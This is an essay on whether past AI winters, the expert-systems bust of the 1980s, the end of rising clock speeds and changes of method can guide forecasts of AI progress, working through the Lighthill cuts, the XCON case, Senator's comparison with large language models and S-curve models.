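# Historical analogies for AI progress: AI winters, the end of Moore's law and changes of method

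## The episodes and the argument drawn from them

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has slowed several times since researchers named the field in the mid-1950s. Some slowdowns came when governments or companies stopped paying for research. In computer hardware, processor speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s after decades of growth. AI researchers also changed their methods twice, and the newer methods succeeded at tasks on which the older ones had made little progress. Forecasters often use these episodes to argue about what will happen next when progress in AI seems to slow.

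In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman notes that shares in the companies running the largest data centres have fallen 27 percent from their peak, and he uses the recessions after earlier bubbles to work out what an AI bust would do to the economy. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) report that three in four technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust.

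### Six episodes

Most arguments of this kind draw on the same few cases. The dates below for the AI episodes come from a series of columns by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* covers the 1960s and 1970s, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* covers the 1980s, and *Between the Booms* covers the methods that came afterwards.

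| Date | Episode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Machine translation cut | American funding dried up after a critical report by ALPAC, a government-sponsored scientific panel |
| 1973 | Cuts in Britain | The mathematician James Lighthill advised against funding ambitious AI research; on the usual account, British support then collapsed |
| Late 1980s | Expert-systems bust | Sales of programs built from specialists' rules slumped and investors stopped backing startups |
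| About 1992 | Turn to statistics | Statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on language processing |
| Mid-2000s | End of rising clock speeds | Shrinking transistors no longer made chips faster at constant power, and processor speeds levelled off |
| 2012 | Deep learning | AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, far outperformed its rivals in the ImageNet image-recognition contest |

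Changes of method take many years, even when they are given a single date. An IBM group was training statistical models of speech in the 1970s, well before the approach became standard. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on back-propagation, the procedure for adjusting a many-layered network, in 1986. In 1996 the company NCR was building a neural network from Bell Labs into its cheque-reading machines. AlexNet came in 2012.

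Historians also disagree about which episodes to include. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, like most popular accounts, calls the crash of the late 1980s the second AI winter, which implies a first one in the 1970s. Haigh denies that the first one happened. He found that membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, in what should have been the worst years, though he grants that a few elite laboratories may have suffered. The number of winters matters to forecasters because it takes at least two to suggest a cycle.

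### Basic terms

An *AI winter* is a period when funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply, though technical progress may continue. The phrase goes back to 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale opened a conference panel by describing a worst case in which every startup fails and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. He said some colleagues were calling this the AI winter, after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating.

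A *plateau* is a period in which a stated measure of performance barely improves. The measure has to be stated because one measure can stay flat while another improves. A *paradigm*, a term the historian of science Thomas Kuhn popularized, is the method, model problems and standards that a research community shares at a given time.

In the paradigm called *symbolic AI*, programs manipulate explicit symbols using rules that people have written. Its main commercial form, the expert system, applies rules collected from human specialists in a narrow field. XCON, the best-known example, started with 480 rules for turning a customer's order for a DEC computer into a manufacturing configuration. A second paradigm, *machine learning*, fits a model's parameters to data instead of having people write the rules. IBM's speech system, for instance, estimated from a large body of text how likely one word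 was to follow another, and used those estimates to guess what a speaker had said.

*Deep learning* is machine learning with many-layered neural networks that learn their own features, meaning the patterns in an image or sound that help to classify it. "Deep" refers to the layers between input and output. The turn to statistics around 1992 and the turn to deep learning in 2012 were separate events. Neural networks did not initially drive the turn to statistics, and they stayed marginal for most of the two decades after it.

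*Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It does not describe how fast they run. Dennard scaling, a separate rule that linked smaller transistors to higher speed at constant power, failed in the mid-2000s. People who date "the end of Moore's law" to those years are often talking about clock speeds.

### Four things that can stagnate

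A claim that AI stagnated in some decade may be about measured performance, research activity, money or reputation. Measured performance is a score on a stated test, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser gets right. Research activity includes conference attendance, society membership, student numbers and published papers. Money includes government grants, private investment and sales. Reputation is harder to count, but it shows in what people are willing to call their work. The Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025) describes an event at which the curator Marc Weber recalled that past busts had made the term "AI" toxic. Companies went on selling rule-based automation through the 1990s under the name "business logic".

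These four can move in opposite directions, as the history of speech recognition shows. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. In 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon Naturally Speaking was producing usable transcripts of continuous speech on home computers. Labels explain part of the divergence. IBM did not regard its speech group's work as AI, so anyone following only work called "AI" would have missed one of the larger advances of the period.

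The downturn also varied by country. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, while the field was shrinking in the United States.

The four are connected. When grants became harder to get after the 1980s, there were fewer openings for graduate students and postdocs. A long enough funding shortage could slow technical work too, but that would need separate evidence. Krugman's figures and those of Warren and Gildea cover share prices and investment. They are evidence about whether funding for AI will fall, not about whether AI systems would stop improving if it did.

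### How an argument by analogy works

Reasoning from a past slowdown to a present one is an argument by analogy. Philosophers give such arguments a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) states roughly as follows:

1. A source case (here, a past episode) resembles a target case (the present) in certain known respects.
2. The source case had some further feature (here, its outcome).
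3. Therefore the target case will have that feature too, or a similar one.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion still false, because the premises only support it, and how strongly depends on the case. John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and at first it always includes the outcome a forecaster wants to predict.

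The worked example below draws on Haigh's comparison of the two eras in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM). The first two rows are similarities, the next three are differences, and the last is the inference.

| AI from the 1970s to the 1990s | AI in the 21st century |
|---|---|
| Heavy hype | Heavier hype |
| Needs the fastest computers | Needs the fastest computers |
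| Mostly government money | Mostly investors' money |
| People write the rules | The system trains itself on masses of data |
| Rarely applied outside the laboratory | Widely applied on large technology platforms |
| *Outcome:* funding and belief fell sharply | *Inferred:* funding and belief will fall sharply |

Counting rows is not a sound way to score an analogy, as an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour are commonly found in groups, but it does not follow that congruent line segments are too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

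So the similarities have to be relevant to the outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that the shared features must be causally connected, in the source case, with the feature one wants to carry over. She added that the known differences between the cases must not include any essential features of the source. Which entries in the table matter therefore depends on what caused the earlier downturn. Suppose companies gave up on expert systems mainly because they had to hire new specialists to maintain the rules. Then the hype common to both periods is weak evidence, and a forecaster should ask whether today's systems impose comparable costs on their buyers. If cuts in public spending were the main cause, the shift to private money matters more, although private investors can leave too.

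Hesse's condition is probably too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred, without a known causal mechanism, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He also proposed an experiment to test the inference, an option that a forecaster of AI funding does not have.

Textbooks add rules of thumb for judging such arguments. An argument from analogy is stronger when several cases point to the same conclusion and when the likeness is in structure rather than surface detail. Ignorance about either case weakens it. A modest conclusion also needs less support than a bold one, so history can more easily support "another AI winter is possible" than "funding will halve within three years". These rules can conflict. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid argued that other planets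 might harbour life because they resemble the Earth. The logician Susan Stebbing later found this not implausible because the claim was so modest, whereas John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planets. People may disagree about arguments from AI's past for the same reasons, since a past case can give a forecaster grounds to take an outcome seriously without giving any estimate of its probability.

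With enough past cases, one can count outcomes instead of looking for a single close match. The set of cases is the *reference class*, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the *base rate*. Gildea's study covers nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, about 200 of which had buildout booms. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Judging how well AI fits the class still requires analogy. Warren and Gildea find that AI has two traits in common with past busts: investors can buy shares in companies devoted purely to AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. But in past busts construction ran ahead of paying customers, while they estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. The base rate alone does not determine how much weight to give that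 difference.

### Three views

Some forecasters conclude that AI booms end in busts. On this view, promises and spending run ahead of what the systems deliver, sponsors eventually notice, and the field loses funding and credibility for years.

Others think each method follows an *S-curve*, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. In their view, the plateau lasts until researchers move to a method with a higher ceiling.

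Others argue that there are too few cases to guide anyone, and that a *selection effect* biases the sample because people remember and count dramatic episodes more readily than dull ones. They prefer to forecast from direct measurements of current systems.

The same history can support more than one of these arguments. Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank drew fourteen lessons from AI's past for the seventieth anniversary of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which launched the field. 张 summarised them for Chinese investors in *人工智能70年* ("Seventy Years of AI"). Cox warns about valuations near historic highs, as someone expecting a bust would. He also traces how AI's methods changed from symbolic logic to today's large language models, and suggests that these models may be replaced in turn.

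Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's long-run future are fundamentally disagreements about history and technological change, which no technical finding will settle. Their best example is the dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book. Kurzweil thinks that successive S-curves, each steeper than the last, add up to unending exponential growth, while Modis thinks that the whole sequence is the middle of one large S-curve.

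For forecasts that reach back to the Big Bang, as Kurzweil's do, Fisher and Severini are probably right. The argument over AI slowdowns is narrower, and a good deal of it turns on questions that records can answer, at least in part:

1. Did stagnation really come before the periods of sustained progress, and was it stagnation in performance, activity, money or reputation? If performance kept improving through the winters, there was no plateau for a new method to end.
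2. When performance did pick up, how much of the gain came from a new method, and how much from applying more computing power and data to an old one?
3. Why did sponsors leave in the earlier busts, and are the same causes at work now?
4. When one source of improvement runs out, as rising clock speeds did, do others make up for it?
5. What happened after recent claims that AI had hit a wall?
6. How many of the cases are independent of one another, and who put them on the list? The expert-systems bust and the fall in AI's reputation in the 1990s, for example, may be one case counted twice.

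## The view that AI booms end in busts

Forecasters who expect a bust point to how AI is funded. They argue that sponsors find it hard to judge unfinished research, so they rely on promises and demonstrations, and when they withdraw, sound projects lose their funding along with the rest. Jerry Kaplan co-founded Teknowledge, one of the companies behind the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. He said at the Computer History Museum event that Teknowledge's business model had rested on incorrect assumptions, and that the same is true of the AI industry today. In *Is an ‘AI winter’ coming?*, Kahn (2025) also looked to earlier slumps for lessons that investors and executives could use.

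In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within about twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU (1971), one of the striking demonstrations that followed, answered typed English questions about a simulated table of blocks, apparently with ease. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Winograd later called the program's famous dialogue carefully scripted and said the program was never reliable, even in its toy world.

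Some of the funding rose and fell in the same way. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) reproduces a panel discussion from the 1984 meeting of the American AI society. An audience member recalled that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had paid several centres to work on understanding continuous speech from 1970 to 1975. People came to see the project as a failure, and severe cuts followed. Roger Schank of Yale, who was on the panel, said a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could probably do it all in ten years. He now doubted that fifty years would be enough.

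The case for expecting another AI winter depends mostly on the one that followed the boom of the 1980s. Nobody disputes that this winter happened, though there is disagreement about whether the 1970s had one too.

### Expert systems and XCON

The boom grew out of a change of mind among researchers. Early programs had relied on general-purpose reasoning, but by the 1970s many of them had concluded that reasoning was of little use without a great deal of knowledge about the subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford concentrated on the knowledge of specialists. His group built Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed Mycin's medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, a "shell" called Emycin that could take rules from other fields.

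Knowledge engineers, a new kind of worker, wrote the rules. They interviewed experts, turned the answers into candidate rules and ran those rules on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and went back to the expert. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

XCON, originally called R1, was the program that convinced industry. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). (Drew McDermott, who described the AI winter, is a different person.) DEC let customers choose from so many options that most orders were unique. A typical order for its VAX-11/780 computer had about 90 components, and some orders left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which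 held up production, and DEC's attempts to write a conventional program for the job had failed.

As John McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years*, he spent several days at DEC learning the task and went home with two manuals. The prototype took about three months of one person's work, had around 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Over the next five months he gave it harder orders and showed the results to DEC's experts. Whenever an expert found a mistake, discussing it led to several more rules. By September 1979 the program had about 750. He was surprised that the special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

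Each of R1's rules was narrow. In one example from *R1* (McDermott, 1980), roughly, if a disk drive with two ports has no controller yet and two controllers of the right type are free, the program attaches the drive to both. Histories usually cite 480 rules, which counts only the configuration rules in the June 1980 version. That version had 772 rules in all. Before adopting the program, DEC tested it on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 errors, all easy to fix.

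XCON worked. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The savings are less certain. The well-known figure of more than 40 million dollars a year is DEC's own, and Haigh applies it to XCON and a related system combined. Middlesex University puts the savings at 25 million.

### Who paid, and for what

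Expert systems gave AI researchers something to sell. Companies formed to offer shells, consulting and finished applications, and one founder remembered a new company appearing what seemed like every week. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates of about $1 billion in investment in 1985 alone.

The programs that salespeople showed to customers could be small. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a program that chose wines using about 40 rules, according to *AI memories*. The same writer remembers a man from United Airlines claiming in 1984 that the airline's in-house pricing system earned over $100 million a year. The writer assumed he had misspoken, but others in the room took him seriously.

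The boom also extended to hardware. Researchers wrote most AI programs in Lisp, and two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run that language efficiently. Texas Instruments also sold such machines.

Governments spent heavily, largely out of fear of Japan. The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project set out to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present it as a threat to the American economy, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested massively in expert systems. Britain responded to the general enthusiasm with its Alvey project, and Europe with the ESPRIT research programme.

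In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, promising Congress direct military applications and using self-driving vehicles as a test case. Its planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster computers.

All these systems lacked knowledge outside a narrow field. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the period, was meant to fix that. Doug Lenat planned to write down an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge by hand, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, the system was supposed to learn the rest by reading. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an industrial consortium that the US government sponsored to counter Japan, paid for the work.

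By 1984 a shortage of money no longer limited AI research. A DARPA official told Schank that the agency had more research money than there were researchers to spend it. A property developer proposed to Schank an industrial park in which every company would make expert systems. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything its expert knew, and he insisted on this even after Schank told him that nobody yet knew how to do that.

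### Why the customers and sponsors left

DEC took delivery of XCON in 1980 and soon found that the program needed continual maintenance. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside the company, explains that DEC kept adding new options, so the program's knowledge needed continual updating. Most of the engineers who took over the maintenance were not AI experts, and none knew the language in which McDermott had written the rules. They needed about a year and a good deal of help from Carnegie Mellon. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To get enough maintainers, DEC started its own school, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

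The program kept changing. It had about 1,000 rules when DEC's engineers took charge, 2,500 when Polit wrote, and 6,200 after seven years. By then about half of the rules changed every year, and DEC was designing a new rule language to make its successor easier to modify. In 1989 the company had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems.

DEC could probably afford the 59 people. Even at 200,000 dollars each, they would have cost less than 12 million dollars a year, well under the lower estimate of what XCON saved. The most famous expert system was therefore a success, so its performance does not explain the bust. But that success depended on a very large, repetitive problem and close ties to a university laboratory. Other companies tried to copy it, and Haigh reports that most of them struggled to build the skills they needed. They had bought software to replace experts but had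 to hire new experts to run it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

The suppliers had misjudged what customers wanted. An empty shell was cheap to make, but most of the cost of an expert system lay in filling it with knowledge, and Senator writes that buyers wanted systems with the knowledge already inside. The programs were also unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. Even a good program might do little for productivity if it helped with only a small part of a job, as diagnosis is for a doctor.

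Makers of Lisp machines faced a separate problem in Sun and Apollo, which sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers. The specialised machines could not keep pace. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987.

Speech recognition went well in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, but other parts disappointed. The agency gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and *AI winter* dates the end of the programme's new AI spending to 1988. DARPA's managers moved computing research towards high-performance numerical work. Budget cuts under President Reagan, as well as the failures, pushed the agency to scale back, so some of the funding might have ended even if the vehicle had driven well.

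The loss of prestige lasted longer. Feigenbaum shared the 1994 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Raj Reddy, who had built speech recognition systems. From 1995 to 2010, no Turing Award went to work in AI.

### How well the 1984 scenario held up

In 1984, Drew McDermott introduced the idea of an AI winter by asking his audience to imagine a worst case five years later. The table compares each part of his scenario with what Haigh, Senator and *AI winter* report.

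| Scenario for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles "fail to roll" and Strategic Computing collapses | Mostly right. DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and changed direction, though the speech work succeeded |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | Half right. The original goals disappeared quietly during the 1990s |
| Every startup fails | Right about the market, wrong about the speed. Sales slumped and investors left, but the four best-known firms lasted until 1998 or later |
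| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | Overstated. Lisp machines lost their market, but DEC still had its 59 maintainers in 1989 |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Overstated. Funding fell sharply in the United States and rose in South Korea |
| Everybody renames their research | Right. Work on neural networks, for instance, continued as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" |

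Haigh writes that the disaster took place just as McDermott had described it. That is a little generous, since McDermott's scenario exaggerated how fast and how completely everything would fail. But it got the direction right, which is impressive for a scenario he called unlikely.

The other panellists were more hopeful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably grow. When the questioner asked whether the cuts to speech research could happen again, he said there was no chance. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. But he foresaw the technical trouble, and criticised the belief that running 30,000 rules on a faster machine would be enough.

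John McDermott doubted that disappointment would drive sponsors away. He argued that a customer who gets something useful, though less than he hoped, becomes better informed and carries on. He thought people would assume they would be luckier next time, as long as a reasonable share of projects succeeded. His argument is still the natural reply to forecasts of a bust. It failed for most buyers in the 1980s, apparently because he considered whether the systems worked but not what buyers would have to pay to keep them working.

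Schank came closest when he said that large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book or two. He predicted that the groups would produce less than their employers expected, and that the companies' presidents would complain to the defence department's leaders, who would then cut research funding. The first half of this prediction matches what Haigh found about skills inside companies. The second half has less support, because Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to its own disappointing projects and the budget.

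The panel is a warning against trusting insiders' confidence during a boom. Its value as a forecast is harder to assess, because few people would now read the transcript if funding had held up and the winter had not come.

### The mechanism, and a boom that did not end this way

Reduced to its steps, the pattern that the cyclical view takes from the 1980s looks like this:

1. Researchers promise large results to a small number of sponsors.
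2. Demonstrations on well-chosen problems make the promises believable.
3. On larger problems the exceptions multiply and the method does not scale.
4. Customers find that upkeep costs more than they had planned for.
5. Sponsors withdraw, and because they are few, each departure takes a large share of the money.
6. Researchers carry on under other names.

Companies can begin renaming their AI work before the bust. At the 1984 panel, a man from a large company said that his group had already replaced "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and was trying to drop the term "AI". Some founders still avoided the term after the bust. Adam Cheyer, who co-founded the company behind the voice assistant Siri, said at the Computer History Museum that he and his partners had not pitched it as AI.

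*AI winter* gives a more psychological account, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, then funders cut back and serious research ends. If moods drive the cycle, a forecaster can treat heavy hype as a sign of a coming bust, but if costs drive it, the forecaster has to look at what customers pay and what they get. The commercial evidence from the 1980s favours costs, since DEC had the hype and the upkeep but also large savings, and it kept its systems running. The evidence from government funding is less clear, because missed targets, changing priorities and budget cuts happened at the same time.

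Haigh's comparison with relational databases supports the same conclusion. A relational database stores records in linked tables that many programs can search. Like expert systems, these databases began as a bold idea, and people disputed whether it was practical. Laboratories built impressive prototypes, the inventors won Turing Awards, and startups with university connections sold the products. Yet the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. So ambitious claims, academic founders and a rush of startups do not by themselves lead to a bust.

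Haigh attributes the difference to the skills customers needed. That can't be the whole explanation, because databases need specialist staff too. Another likely reason is that one database can serve every department of a company, which spreads the cost of running it, whereas XCON's rules were useful only for configuring DEC's computers. If so, technologies with broad uses are less exposed to this kind of bust than narrow ones. But this is only one pair of cases, and Haigh chose it already knowing the outcome.

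### Senator's comparison with large language models

In a paper he presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Ted Senator, an independent consultant, asks what became of earlier AI techniques once people understood their limits. He sets aside whether language models can reason or will reach human-level intelligence.

He finds several similarities between the two booms. Both centre on one technique for capturing human knowledge and depend on specialised hardware. In both, the technique takes over the research conferences before many applications are in use. The number of AAAI papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from one in 2022 to two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the companion conference for applications already in use, such titles first appeared in 2025, on four of nine papers. He also cites a finding from MIT's NANDA project that 95 percent of companies'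 generative AI pilot projects were failing, which recalls the trouble firms had with expert systems.

His count for the 1980s is much lower, with eight papers in 1980 and nine in 1982 that had "expert" or "expert system" in the title. He concludes that interest in language models dwarfs the earlier enthusiasm, which is true in absolute numbers. But he does not correct for the size of the early conferences, which he notes were far smaller, so we cannot tell from his counts whether language models take up a larger share of research than expert systems did.

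One difference he notes is that corporate investment is now hundreds of times larger. Lisp machines also sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, while today's chips come from some of the richest companies in the world and fit into ordinary computing infrastructure. A third difference is that engineers wrote an expert system's rules by hand, and anyone could read them, whereas a language model learns from text on the internet. Its knowledge is therefore broad and easy to obtain, but nobody has checked it, and it is stored in numbers that people can hardly examine.

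This last difference matters most for the mechanism above. Collecting rules was the main cost of building an expert system, and language models remove that cost. Their users have other work instead, such as checking answers and connecting the model to company records. We can't tell from the 1980s whether that work costs enough to drive customers away.

Senator describes three ways in which a boom can end. In *disillusionment*, inflated expectations are not met, research funding dries up, companies close their pilot projects, and researchers avoid the term "AI" in their proposals. This happened with expert systems. In *realism*, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

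He thinks, and hopes, that slow deflation is far more likely than either extreme. One extreme is that larger models lead to general intelligence. He does not rule this out, but says that OpenAI's GPT-5, released just before he wrote, made it less convincing. The other is a disaster in which companies race to deploy systems they do not understand, people lose money or lives, and governments respond with heavy regulation while funding disappears. The resulting winter would have a different cause from the one that followed the expert-systems boom, which did not end in such a disaster.

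The paper is therefore weaker evidence for a coming crash than its subject suggests. The one precedent it describes in detail ended in disillusionment, but the author expects a soft landing and gives no estimate or argument to show that this is more likely.

Senator is more definite about what would remain after a bust. He expects language models to become one more tool for developers, usually as a component of a larger system, as rule processing did after the expert-systems companies disappeared. Database makers such as Oracle built rule processing into their products, and expert-system shells moved to personal computers. Some ideas from the period also influenced object-oriented programming. Senator expects new ideas to then take over research, and he lists candidates from two 2025 reports, including systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and AI with a physical body.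 He advises researchers to be careful about their claims and to start from a customer's problem instead of looking for uses for a technique.

### One bust, and what outlived it

Senator counts an earlier winter, from the mid-1970s to 1980. If Haigh is right to reject it, there is no interval between busts to measure, and no way to tell whether the bust of the 1980s was part of a recurring pattern or an accident.

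People who hold the cyclical view can reply with examples from outside AI. At the 1984 panel, a mathematician in the audience said that most areas of high technology went through booms and busts. In the early 1960s universities could not train enough mathematicians, and by the end of the decade many people with doctorates in mathematics could not find jobs in the subject. Warren and Gildea's technology booms provide many more cases. But a forecast based on such cases gives little information about AI in particular, and relational databases show that closely related technologies can turn out differently.

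Their better reply is that the argument doesn't depend on a long series of past busts. If high upkeep and a small group of sponsors brought down expert systems, the same combination could end another boom, whether or not it had also caused earlier busts. But this argument makes a bust likely only where those conditions hold, and someone has to show that they do.

The other difficulty with this view is that a good deal of the work survived the busts. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces the development of mainstream configuration software from XCON and other rule-based configurators through later designs. Cyc fell far short of Lenat's hopes, partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build, but a private company took it over in 1994 and still develops it. DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab became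 a foundation for later autonomous vehicles.

Senator's own figures show that expert systems were still in use after the boom ended. In 1989, 6 of the 30 papers at the conference for deployed applications had "expert" in their titles, as did 5 of 16 in both 1993 and 1994. Over the same years, expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main research conference. The numbers are small and titles are a rough guide, but the figures suggest that researchers lost interest sooner than users did.

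This is consistent with the claim that funding and belief in AI collapsed, but it limits who should worry about a bust. Someone who invested in an expert-systems startup in 1986 had good reason to fear one, while a manufacturer that needed software to check its orders could still get it in the 1990s.

Estimates of how long the bust lasted differ by more than a decade. Senator ends it in the mid-1990s. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump and points out that in 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and that the rate was still falling. A forecaster estimating how long another winter would last therefore has to rely on one episode whose length is disputed.

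## The view that a plateau lasts until a new method replaces the old

The bust of the 1980s also has a technical explanation, which is that expert systems stalled because people can write and maintain only so many rules, and that progress resumed once researchers adopted methods that learn from data. A forecaster who accepts this will take a plateau today as evidence about the current method, and will expect progress to resume when a new one replaces it.

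The view's main strength is that progress often stalls because of the limits of one method, when other methods could take the same problem much further. XCON was burdened by the upkeep of its handwritten rules, but this limit did not hold back IBM's statistical work on speech. A stall also makes researchers more likely to try an untested rival, because they give up much less by leaving a stalled method than by leaving one that is still producing results.

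A new method may exist for years before it replaces the old one. The back-propagation paper came out 26 years before AlexNet. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, recalls that graphics chips were a niche product for games and animation when he first tried them for scientific simulation in 2007, and that it took seven years of small demonstrations to win over the sceptics. AI researchers later came to depend on the same chips. So the next method may be maturing elsewhere while the leading measure shows little progress. Shukla makthe stronger claim that a graph flattens "right before the next axis gets invented".

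### One S-curve, then two

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. It gives performance P in year t as

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the year in which performance reaches half the ceiling), and r sets how steeply the curve rises. Performance, P, grows at the proportional rate r(1 − P/K). This rate is almost r when performance is far below the ceiling, so growth looks exponential, with performance multiplying by nearly the same factor every year. The rate falls to half of r at the midpoint and is close to zero near the ceiling.

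Suppose two methods contribute to the same score. The first has a ceiling of 40 points and a midpoint in year 10. The second has a ceiling of 60 points and a midpoint in year 40. Both have an r of 0.5.

| Year | First method | Second method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| 20 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| 25 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 |
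| 30 | 40.0 | 0.4 | 40.4 |
| 35 | 40.0 | 4.6 | 44.6 |
| 40 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| 45 | 40.0 | 55.4 | 95.4 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |

From just after year 17 until almost year 32, the total stays between 39 and 41. An analyst in year 25 who has all the scores so far can't tell from them whether a second method is coming. The total that year is 40.01 if one is coming and 39.98 if there will never be one, and no real test could detect a difference of 0.03 points. Moving the second midpoint from year 40 to year 60 would make just as little difference to the scores up to year 25, so the flat data fit a short pause, a long pause and a final ceiling equally well.

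Early gains in the recovery are also very weak evidence of how far the new method will go. If the second method had a ceiling of 600 instead of 60, and its midpoint moved to about year 44.6, it would still contribute 0.4 points in year 30, and in year 35 it would contribute 4.9 instead of 4.6.

The table assumes that the two methods' contributions add together. If the new method instead replaces the old one, the best available score stays at 40 until year 41, when the second method overtakes the first. But separate tests of the second method would have shown its score growing elevenfold between years 30 and 35. During a plateau, weaker methods that are improving quickly are therefore better evidence of a successor than the leading score is, although many of them will level off before they catch up.

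Scores may also level off because of the test itself. Shukla fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and concluded that going from 90 to 95 percent would take more than five times as much computation. He anchored the curve on only two models, so the estimate is weakly supported. Scores on such a test must also flatten eventually because they cannot exceed 100 percent, even if the systems keep improving at everything else.

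### Kurzweil's chain of technologies

The example shows that a second method could end a plateau. To expect one, a forecaster needs some reason to think that successors keep arriving. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, offered computing as the evidence for his chain of S-curves, in which a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. He counted five technologies:

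1. Electromechanical calculators, such as the punch-card machines of the 1890 US census
2. Relay computers, which codebreakers used in the Second World War
3. Vacuum-tube computers, such as the one with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election
4. Computers built from separate transistors, which served the first space launches
5. Integrated circuits, the technology that Moore's law describes

The change from tubes to transistors fits his account well. Engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until they could not shrink them further and still keep the vacuum. People thought the growth of computing would end there, but the transistor allowed it to continue.

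Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per thousand dollars of 49 well-known machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He also gave a reason for the trend. He assumed that the computing power a fixed sum buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He also assumed that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to that computing power, because better computers help people learn more. Under these assumptions, both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises.

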